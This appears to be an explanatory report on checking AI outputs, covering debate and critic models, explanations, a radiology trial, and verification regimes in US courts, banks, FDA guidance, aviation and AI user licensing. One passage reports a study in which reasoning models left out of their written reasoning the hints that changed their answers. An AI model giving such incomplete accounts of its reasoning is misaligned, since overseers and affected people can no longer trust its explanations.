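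Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested stepwise checking in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also from 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a second model on these labels. For each of 500 competition problems, the second model picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for a majority vote. Checking steps helped, but the checker was itself a model and still picked a wrong solution for more than a fifth of the problems. Today's models solve such problems easily, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

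#### Critics and debates

A critic is a second model that lists the faults it finds in the first one's output. A person can then check each alleged fault, which is often easier than finding it. Anything the critic doesn't mention remains unchecked. The best pairing in Song's experiment missed 43% of the planted errors, and models tend to make the same mistakes, so if a critic finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that the output is correct.

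In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge who could not answer the question alone. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can pick the honest side without knowing the subject. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a long story that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate.

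These are large gains, but the setting was favourable. One of the two answers was always right, and the judges saw verified quotations from a text that contained it. If two models debate whether a borrower will default, no text contains the answer. Both sides may also accept a false premise, such as a misread income figure, and then the judge will never hear it challenged. Even in the favourable setting, human judges were wrong about one time in eight.

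### Explanations

An explanation is the weakest of these by-products because it may contain nothing that the reader can check. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel argue that regulators have relied on explanations too much. They cite research in which explanation methods were unreliable or misleading and explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Making a complex system explainable can also cost money, delay its use or reduce its accuracy. Validation measures outcomes, so a regulator can apply it to a system that nobody understands. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would require testing before and after deployment, with independent auditors, and suggest strict liability to give developers a reason to test properly.

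Their typology places systems on two axes, validity and explainability:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Reliable and open to inspection, such as a simple regression model for managing stock | Reliable but inscrutable, such as many deep-learning systems |
| **Not valid** | "Pre-valid": understandable but not fully tested, so suitable for exploration and supervised trials, not high-stakes use | Unreliable and inscrutable, such as a flawed credit-scoring system. Some may need a ban |

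Under the typology, a hospital should prefer a well-tested opaque system to an untested one with good explanations. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and would still demand explanations where the burden is reasonable. "Pre-valid" is a generous label for a system that has failed its tests, since it may never become valid. Their argument also assumes that someone can test the outcomes. Nobody can do that for a patient whose cardiac arrest the staff may have prevented, or for a borrower whom the bank refused, so the case for validation over explanation is much weaker there. They also leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that change.

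#### Do explanations help doctors?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from images and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five gave no clear benefit.

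Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their data give only mixed support for this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't, so the doctors who saw the reasoning also received better advice. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. That restriction also removed the cases where the advice differed most.

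The radiologists' catch rate is a more direct test of the claim. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists rejected the diagnosis about 70% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 69% with the bare format, but they rejected the top diagnosis on the list of five only 20% of the time. They therefore caught far more errors with the reasoning than with the list, which may have encouraged automation bias, but about as many as with the bare format, which gave almost no explanation. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which suggests that many did not check it closely.

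GPT-4 is an old model, and each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that could make the remaining ones harder to notice. The experiment also did not measure harm to patients, so it can't show whether the undetected errors were the dangerous ones.

#### Does the explanation describe what happened?

A model's explanation can leave out something that affected its answer, though people often read it as an account of how the model reached that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are several generations old, and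 the rates may differ in newer ones.

Such an omission matters a great deal when the reader wants to know the real cause. Suppose a credit model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation cites low income. Even if her income is low and every statement in the explanation is true, she would still not learn why the bank refused her. To find out, someone would have to change only the postcode in her file and see whether the decision changes.

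For other purposes, it doesn't matter whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A mathematical proof is valid even if the model found the result another way, and a radiologist can judge an argument about a scan on its merits. This is the best argument for using explanations. If the text describes a shadow in the left lung and the scan shows it in the right, the radiologist has found an error that she might have missed in a bare diagnosis. But she needs to know the field and look at the scan herself, and finding no error doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Someone without her training might find the same explanation convincing and be unable to notice the mistake.

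### Outputs with nothing useful to check

Some of the most serious outputs come with nothing easier to check that would settle whether they are right. If a model puts a patient's risk of cardiac arrest tonight at 70%, a nurse can confirm the blood pressure and laboratory results it cites. She can't confirm that they add up to 70% rather than 30%, and a long explanation would only give her more reasons she can't weigh. The same problem affects a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, and claims about what a suspect intended when he sent a message or how a patient would have fared on a different drug.

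Such outputs may come with true facts and sensible arguments, and checking those will remove some errors. But it does not check the last step, from the facts to the probability or judgement. Where outcomes are known, a good record on similar cases can support that step. A hospital, court or bank without such a record relies on the step without evidence that it is right.

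## What do courts, banks, medicine and aviation ask for?

Long before language models existed, judges, bank supervisors, drug regulators and aviation authorities had to deal with results they could not check one by one. A juror cannot redo a toxicologist's analysis. The usual solution is to test the method, model or tool that produces the results. The four fields differ in who does the testing and in what they do when nobody can test it.

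### Expert evidence in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The witness must have relevant expertise, and the side that calls the witness must also show the judge that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
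- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Parts (c) and (d) match PCAST's distinction between a sound method and its proper application. The judge doesn't have to find that the opinion is right. If the judge admits the testimony, the other side cross-examines the expert, and then the jury decides how much of the testimony to believe.

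The Supreme Court explained how judges should assess a scientific method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. Judges should consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. These factors are not a checklist, and a judge may give some of them little weight. The Court also said that the "reliability" of scientific evidence depends on its scientific validity, so consistency alone is not enough. Some states use other tests, such as the Frye test of general acceptance applied in *Matter of Weber*.

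### The proposal to test machines like experts

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If an expert bases her opinion on AI output, the judge can examine that output as part of her method. But if a technician runs a facial-recognition program and tells the jury that it matched the defendant, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, because he offers no opinion of his own and may not know how the program works.

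Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The original draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, and required it to satisfy Rule 702(a)–(d) if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the proposal for comment. According to the National Law Review, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department against.

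The public could comment on the rule from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The report and minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

#### Which machines?

Many critics thought the draft covered too much. WLF (2026), a comment from the Washington Legal Foundation, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers, but the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the exemption consistently. Its comment, AAJ (2026), noted that a mercury thermometer isn't a machine and is very different from a Google Maps search. According to the National Law Review, the association also feared the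 rule would make routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to admit.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, she illustrated the distinction with Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. A copy of the messages on a phone is not a conclusion, but if the software analyses the messages and names the owner's key contact, it is doing an analyst's work, and someone should have to show that it does that work well. Roth's wording spares judges from having to decide whether the software counts as AI.

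The committee instead limited its redraft to "artificial intelligence", which a 2020 statute defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition excludes faxes and emails but seems to cover both a satnav's estimated arrival time and a facial-recognition match. The redraft exempts some everyday tools through an exception for facts that judges can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The Justice Department objected that this exception is too subjective to protect accepted technologies.

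#### Is a new rule needed?

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. It argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence, and that the problem has not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders are already seeing this kind of evidence. Roth added that a judge today could admit Cellebrite's analysis through a non-expert witness without applying Rule 702.

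These positions are partly compatible, since a judge may have the power to demand an expert but not use it. How often that happens is an open question. The judiciary's survey of 931 judges, only 15 of whom had dealt with an alleged deepfake, covered faked recordings, so it does not show how often parties offer genuine AI output without an expert.

#### Who pays, and who answers questions?

Experts on complex AI systems are expensive. Some critics warned of an uneven contest between poor and rich litigants, and others thought parties would use the rule to cause delay, according to the National Law Review. But if experts are optional, a party can offer AI evidence without one, and the other side can't cross-examine a program. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an association that campaigns on court procedure, raised this problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*,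 asking the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions.

Some commenters feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI without experts. Roth disagreed, writing in a comment that Law360 quotes that "the status quo already allows this."

The committee considered three redrafts. One required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert. In "exceptional circumstances", the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate. Roth understood "provide" to allow written evidence from an expert, which would reduce the cost.

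A witness quoted in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also objected to Rule 702's tests, calling their wording "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses", and wanted separate standards for machines. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that an expert who used AI would then face two sets of standards. The redraft therefore copies the four requirements of Rule 702 into Rule 707.

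#### What a judge would look at

The explanatory note to the redraft is more specific than the rule. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether the output can be reproduced or audited
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the other side can get access
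- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

Reproducibility is thus one consideration among several, and a judge would not automatically exclude an output because a rerun gave a different result. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The party may overcome this if an expert explains how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. This is close to Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's argument that testing can justify the use of an opaque system. Validation studies don't help when there are no reliable answers to check the system against, as with claims about a suspect's intent.

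#### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to publish its redraft for comment until technical experts and lawyers had discussed it at the autumn meeting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the judiciary's rule-making, took no action on it in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

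At the autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October, the panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

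Lawyers are using existing rules to find out how experts use AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to disclose its expert's prompts because they were part of her method. That order is on hold until a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case, an expert for 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury could consider that request as evidence of bias without knowing how ChatGPT works.

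Ontario may act sooner than the US federal courts. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal, now with the province's attorney general, that would require parties to disclose which AI system generated their evidence, how it was trained and what prompts it was given. Judges would still decide whether the evidence was reliable.

### Banks and effective challenge

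A court examines a method when someone wants to use its result in a case. A bank may use one model for millions of decisions, so supervisors want the bank to scrutinize the model before and throughout its use.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should validate models in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, in which objective, informed people critically examine a model, identify its limits and get it changed where necessary. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching a model by June has little incentive to find faults in it. A skilled outsider has a better incentive, but her review achieves little if the head of lending can ignore it.

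SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether the model's theory, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose, monitor whether it works as intended while the bank uses it, and compare its outputs with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 20 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number would usually fall between 11 and 29. With 35 defaults, the bank should suspect that the model understates the risk. But a recession can push many borrowers into default at once, so reviewers also have to consider whether an unusual year explains the extra defaults.

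Under the guidance, a bank that cannot validate a model before using it, for example because there is too little data, should document the gap, tell the model's users and senior management, and compensate with other controls, such as limiting the size of loans that rely on the model or having an underwriter approve each one. If validation reveals serious faults, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until they are fixed. This is more permissive than Rule 702, under which the court should exclude expert testimony if the party offering it cannot show that the expert's method is reliable. A bank can often limit the amount it stands to lose, but a judge can't limit reliance on an opinion in the same way.

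A bank that buys a model from a vendor must still validate it. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can vary the inputs, compare the outputs with another model's and track the results. These methods suit a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot that summarises loan files, because the chatbot produces prose rather than a score.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised model-risk guidance, SR 26-2. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have to manage the risks of these systems, whose outputs are often the hardest to reproduce and score, but they have no model-risk guidance written for them.

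### Medicine and the context of use

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The approach starts from the particular decision that the evidence will inform. The draft does not cover AI used only for drug discovery. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the agency in another way.

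The draft illustrates the process with a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The process has seven steps:

1. Define the question. Here it is which participants can safely go without a day of observation in hospital.
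2. Define the *context of use*, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Here both are high, because the model alone would send people home and a reaction there could kill them.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use. The plan describes the model, its training data and the tests, and should be stricter when the risk is higher. The FDA encourages companies to discuss it with the agency early.
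5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

A model can therefore be acceptable for one use and not for another. If doctors also gave every participant a blood test that detects the reaction early, the same model would have less influence, and the company might need less evidence about it.

The evidence could still be hard to get. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 "low-risk" participants, none of whom had the reaction, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of such participants have it. It can find them in the earlier trials, where everyone stayed in hospital, so it doesn't have to send anyone home to test the claim. As with any solved cases, these participants must resemble the new ones and be absent from the training data.

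Under the draft, if the model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test the model more rigorously, add controls, or change the model. Otherwise, it has to give up the proposed use. Adding other evidence is often the most practical option when nobody can check individual outputs, but it works only if that evidence is independent of the model.

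### Aviation and tools that nobody double-checks

Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy a large airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed and verified the software.

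Engineers use software tools to write and check flight software. DO-330, a 2011 standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA, covers these tools. A tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Engineers don't have to qualify the tool if they check its output as thoroughly as they would have without the tool.

The strictness of qualification depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how dangerous a failure of the flight software would be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A, and Level D is software whose failure would have only minor effects. Tool qualification levels (TQL) run from 1, the strictest, to 5:

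| What the tool could do wrong | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to skip other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the one check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The user of a TQL-5 tool mainly has to show that it meets its stated requirements in the environment where engineers will use it, while a TQL-1 tool has to be developed about as rigorously as the most critical flight software.

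Under these rules, an engineer could use a language model to draft flight code without qualifying the model, if people and qualified tools fully verify the code. The model would then save less work, because verification is a large part of the work. To skip that verification for Level A software, the company would need to qualify the model at TQL-1. A language model seems unlikely to reach that level, because nobody can trace its weights to written requirements. Repeatability would be another obstacle. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for flight software, allowed qualification only for tools that gave the same output from the same input in the same environment.

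A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also covers machine learning inside the aircraft. It sets out *learning assurance*, which adds evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about code. For a camera system that recognises runways, the developer would define the conditions in which it will work, such as the light, the weather and the types of runway, and show that the data cover them. The developer would then test the trained model on separate data, check that small changes in an image don't change the answer, and verify the version installed on the aircraft. If too much uncertainty remains, a conventional backup or closer supervision can reduce the risk. EASA proposed formal guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07).

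The list of conditions makes the claim narrow enough to test. It also shows when the evidence no longer applies, for instance when snow covers the runway markings and the data included no snow. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list because its users may ask it anything.

### A score for the whole arrangement

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, want one report format that would apply to all such fields. They argue that understanding a system's internal workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether to use it, and that permission should attach to a particular use rather than to a model. Their "Verification Coverage" has six components:

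| Component | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose |
| Verifier strength | A formal, empirical or institutional check on the outputs |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan to detect failures and changes after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named person or organisation responsible for the use |
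| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, with records of response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Thresholds fixed in advance for restricting or withdrawing the system, and a named person to act on them |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

Verification Coverage = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

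A hospital system with five components in place but no monitoring would have an average of 0.83 and a minimum of 0, so the hospital could not use it. Under the minimum rule, a developer cannot make up for a missing appeal process with a better benchmark score. A result of 1 would only allow the responsible institution to consider the use.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficiently documented". Two assessors could score the same monitoring plan differently, one giving it a 1 and the other a 0, which would reverse the overall result. A score of 1 is also a poor guide to how good a check is. A reviewer who catches 95% of wrong outputs and one who catches 40% might both count as a check, although the first lets through a twelfth as many errors.

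Konrad and colleagues also rate five existing fields as high, medium or low on each of the six components. Every field has at least one low, so all five fail if a low rating counts as 0. They rate medicine low on monitoring, citing a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA (9.0%) had a prospective post-release study planned. Credit is high on contestability, because US law gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, but low on monitoring. Criminal justice is low on four components. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about whole fields, so a particular hospital or bank could do better. The credit ratings may also be too low for banks, since they concern the law on refusals, while SR 11-7 had called for continuing monitoring of models since 2011.

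An output that nobody can check at all has a verifier strength of 0, and Konrad and colleagues would forbid its autonomous use in consequential decisions. They would still allow the system to support a decision by a named, accountable person. An injured patient or refused borrower could then hold that person responsible, but the person would still have no way to tell whether the output is right.

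| Field | What is tested | Who tests it | Before or after use | If testing is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, Rule 702 | The expert's data and method, and how the expert applied them | The party offering the evidence makes the case, the other side attacks it, and the judge decides | Before the jury relies on it | The judge should exclude the testimony. For AI output without an expert, no dedicated federal rule exists |
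| Banks, SR 11-7 and its successor | The model's design, data and results | People independent of the model's developers, under the eye of supervisors | Both | Under SR 11-7, the bank documents the gap, informs management and adds controls. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI |
| Drug submissions, FDA draft of 2025 | The model's credibility for one context of use | The company, with review by the FDA | Before the decision, and again if the model changes | The company relies more on other evidence, adds controls or gives up the use |
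| Aviation tools, DO-330 | The tool's performance against its requirements and, at stricter levels, its development | The tool's developer and user, with oversight by the aviation authority | Before anyone relies on unverified output | Engineers verify the output in full or do not use the tool |
| Verification Coverage (a proposal) | Six features of a particular use | Independent assessors | Both | No autonomous use in consequential decisions |

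## What licences or certificates for AI users have been proposed?

The rules for courts, banks, drug companies and aircraft makers mostly require tests of the method or tool behind a result, but some proposals would require tests of the person using it. A *licence* is permission to do something that is illegal without it, such as driving. A *certificate* attests that someone is competent, and may be optional.

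In AI policy, licensing can apply to the developer, the system or the user. A developer licence would restrict who may build powerful systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. A system licence would permit one product to do a stated job, such as reading breast scans. A user licence would restrict who may operate a product already on the market.

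### The AI driver's licence

One fairly detailed proposal, written when GPT-4o was among the best models, is for an "AI driver's licence". Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first have to study its safe and ethical use and pass an exam. Companies that offer such systems would have to check that each customer held a licence, and both companies and users would face penalties for breaking the rule.

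An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would set the licence requirements, so that each country wouldn't have to write its own. Independent organisations would run the exams and issue the licences. Governments would put the requirements into law, audit the issuers and check that AI companies turned away unlicensed customers.

Studying and taking the exam would take roughly five to twelve hours in total, probably online. A single licence would cover all advanced systems, because AI changes too quickly for specialised licences, like those for lorries, to stay useful. The licence would be permanent, although according to the proposal an expiry date might be wise. Applicants would not need a background check, because it would add cost and delay.

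The proposal counts a model as advanced if it falls in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, but that category depends on how people use a system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. A manager could use the same chatbot for both tasks and need a licence only for the ranking. The company that runs the chatbot can't tell from her account what she will ask, so it would have to require every user to have a licence or monitor what they type.

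The licence is meant to reduce malicious use and failures within organisations. It seems better suited to preventing organisational failures, because the training could teach a careless employee not to paste patient records into a public chatbot, but a fraudster could also study for twelve hours and pass the exam. The licence would not require a background check. Switzerland's firearm licence, one of the proposal's comparisons, does require one, though it requires no safety training.

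Licensing users does not establish whether outputs are right. A licensed nurse, for example, would not learn from a course in ethics and safe use whether a particular risk score is right. The proposal also acknowledges that a model may behave unsafely even when its user acts properly.

### Learning from the military

A 2023 essay in TIME takes as its model the US armed forces, which entrust very powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. Service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral exams before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much the person may decide alone, so there are many classes of qualification.

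Qualified people still get tired, bored or stressed, so the military also relies on checklists. Whole units must qualify too, so an aircraft carrier and its group of pilots must show that they can operate together. Some decisions also need a superior's permission. For example, an officer authorised to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types.

The essay proposes the same layers for AI. Vetting would keep potentially dangerous systems from people who want to impersonate or stalk others. Training would help well-meaning users who don't understand the technology, such as a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to prepare a brief. For some uses, such as designing biological agents, each user would have a unique identifier, like a driver's licence number, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse.

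An identifier would show who ran a query, which helps to establish responsibility but not whether the answer was right. Requiring a second person's permission could provide a check on the answer, depending on what that person knows. Suppose a bank requires a senior underwriter to approve every large loan that its model recommends. She may find an income figure that the model misread if she examines the applicant's payslips, but if she sees only the model's score, she has no more reason to trust it than the junior colleague who ran the model.

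The armed forces can enforce their qualifications because they control the weapons and command the people who use them. The essay acknowledges this advantage and suggests that regulation and economic incentives could replace it in civilian life. It proposes that professional bodies and governments first collect incidents of AI harm, then run pilot schemes in several places and compare costs and benefits. This order is sensible because trials are needed to find out whether trained users catch more errors.

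### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the organisations that use AI instead of licensing individuals. Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces the article's original wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the literacy duty from 27 July 2026. Article 26(2), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers people who oversee high-risk systems.

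| | Article 4 before the change | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People covered** | Staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf | The same people | People who oversee high-risk systems |
| **The organisation's duty** | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
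| **Level each person must reach** | "Sufficient", as far as the organisation can ensure it | None guaranteed, as the text now states | "Necessary" competence, with no fixed standard |
| **Start date** | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller firms. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed removing the direct duty on organisations, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form.

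Neither version of Article 4 amounts to a licence. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the current duty doesn't require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator still advises organisations to record who took which training and to offer refresher courses, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also expects organisations to document their training but not to certify each person's competence, so a hospital could comply without testing anyone.

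Article 26(2) is more demanding. It requires authority, and SR 11-7, the US guidance on bank models, similarly calls for reviewers to have influence as well as competence. A nurse who recognises a wrong output can't protect the patient if hospital rules forbid her to override the software. However, the article doesn't prescribe an exam or explain how to measure competence. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that organisations often assume an organisational chart is enough. Such a chart may show who has authority but not who can recognise a wrong output.

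Article 26(2) was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore install recruitment software in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the Act's standard for overseers, as long as the design stayed much the same.

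### New Jersey and the professions

Doctors, engineers and pharmacists already need a licence to practise, so a state could add rules on AI to those licences instead of creating a new one. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4731* (2026), a bill introduced in March, takes this approach. The state's Division of Consumer Affairs would write a model policy on generative AI for the professions it regulates, and each professional board would adopt it with any changes its profession needed.

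The original bill gave the Division three months to write the policy and the boards about six more to adopt it. An amended version extends these periods to six and nine months, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. In autumn 2026 the bill was pending in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, and neither chamber had passed it. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, told legislators that it did not oppose the bill's goal.

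A4731 doesn't require professionals to take a course or exam. It also doesn't define a violation or set a penalty, so much would depend on the model policy and on each board. Mondaq's article argues that one policy for so many professions may be too general to help any of them, or may suit one profession but not another. It suggests instead a common list of topics, such as verification, record-keeping and incident reporting, with each board deciding when a professional must verify an output independently.

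The bill's definition of generative AI could also exempt the most careful users from the policy. The definition covers systems that produce unscripted outputs "with limited or no human oversight". A doctor who checks every AI draft could argue that her oversight is more than limited, so the policy doesn't apply to her. The boards could reject that argument by reading the phrase as a description of how the system generates text, regardless of what the doctor does with it afterwards.

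A related bill, described in the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Assembly, No. 4733* (2026), would bar companies from advertising generative AI as able to practise a regulated profession.

Lawyers fall outside A4731, but their courts and professional bodies have gone further than most. Mondaq's article describes several approaches:

- A California law, SB 574, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers confidentiality, the verification and correction of AI-assisted material, and lawyers' personal review of the authorities they cite. It also requires disclosure to the court when lawyers use generative AI in documents they submit.
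- Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to affirm that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers.
- New Jersey's Supreme Court has published a template for law firms' AI policies. The template warns that adopting a policy is not a "safe harbor", so a firm can't escape responsibility for a mistake by pointing to the document.

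Florida's rule has an advantage over a user licence because it applies to each filing. A lawyer with years of AI training must still check that every case she cites is real, and a litigant with no training can do the same by looking the cases up. The rule works because citations are easy to check, so a similar declaration about a risk score that nobody can check would be of little use.

### Certificates from AI companies

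AI companies and training providers also offer optional certificates. Anthropic has an exam called Claude Certified Architect – Foundations. According to the *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide* from the training company CloudThat, the exam costs $125 and gives candidates 120 minutes to answer 60 questions based on realistic scenarios. To pass, they need a scaled score of 720 out of 1,000, which isn't the same as 72% correct because the scale starts at 100.

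The questions cover five areas:

| Area | Weight |
|---|---|
| Designing AI agents | 27% |
| Configuring Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 20% |
| Writing prompts | 20% |
| Designing tools and connecting them to the model | 18% |
| Managing the information that the model receives | 15% |

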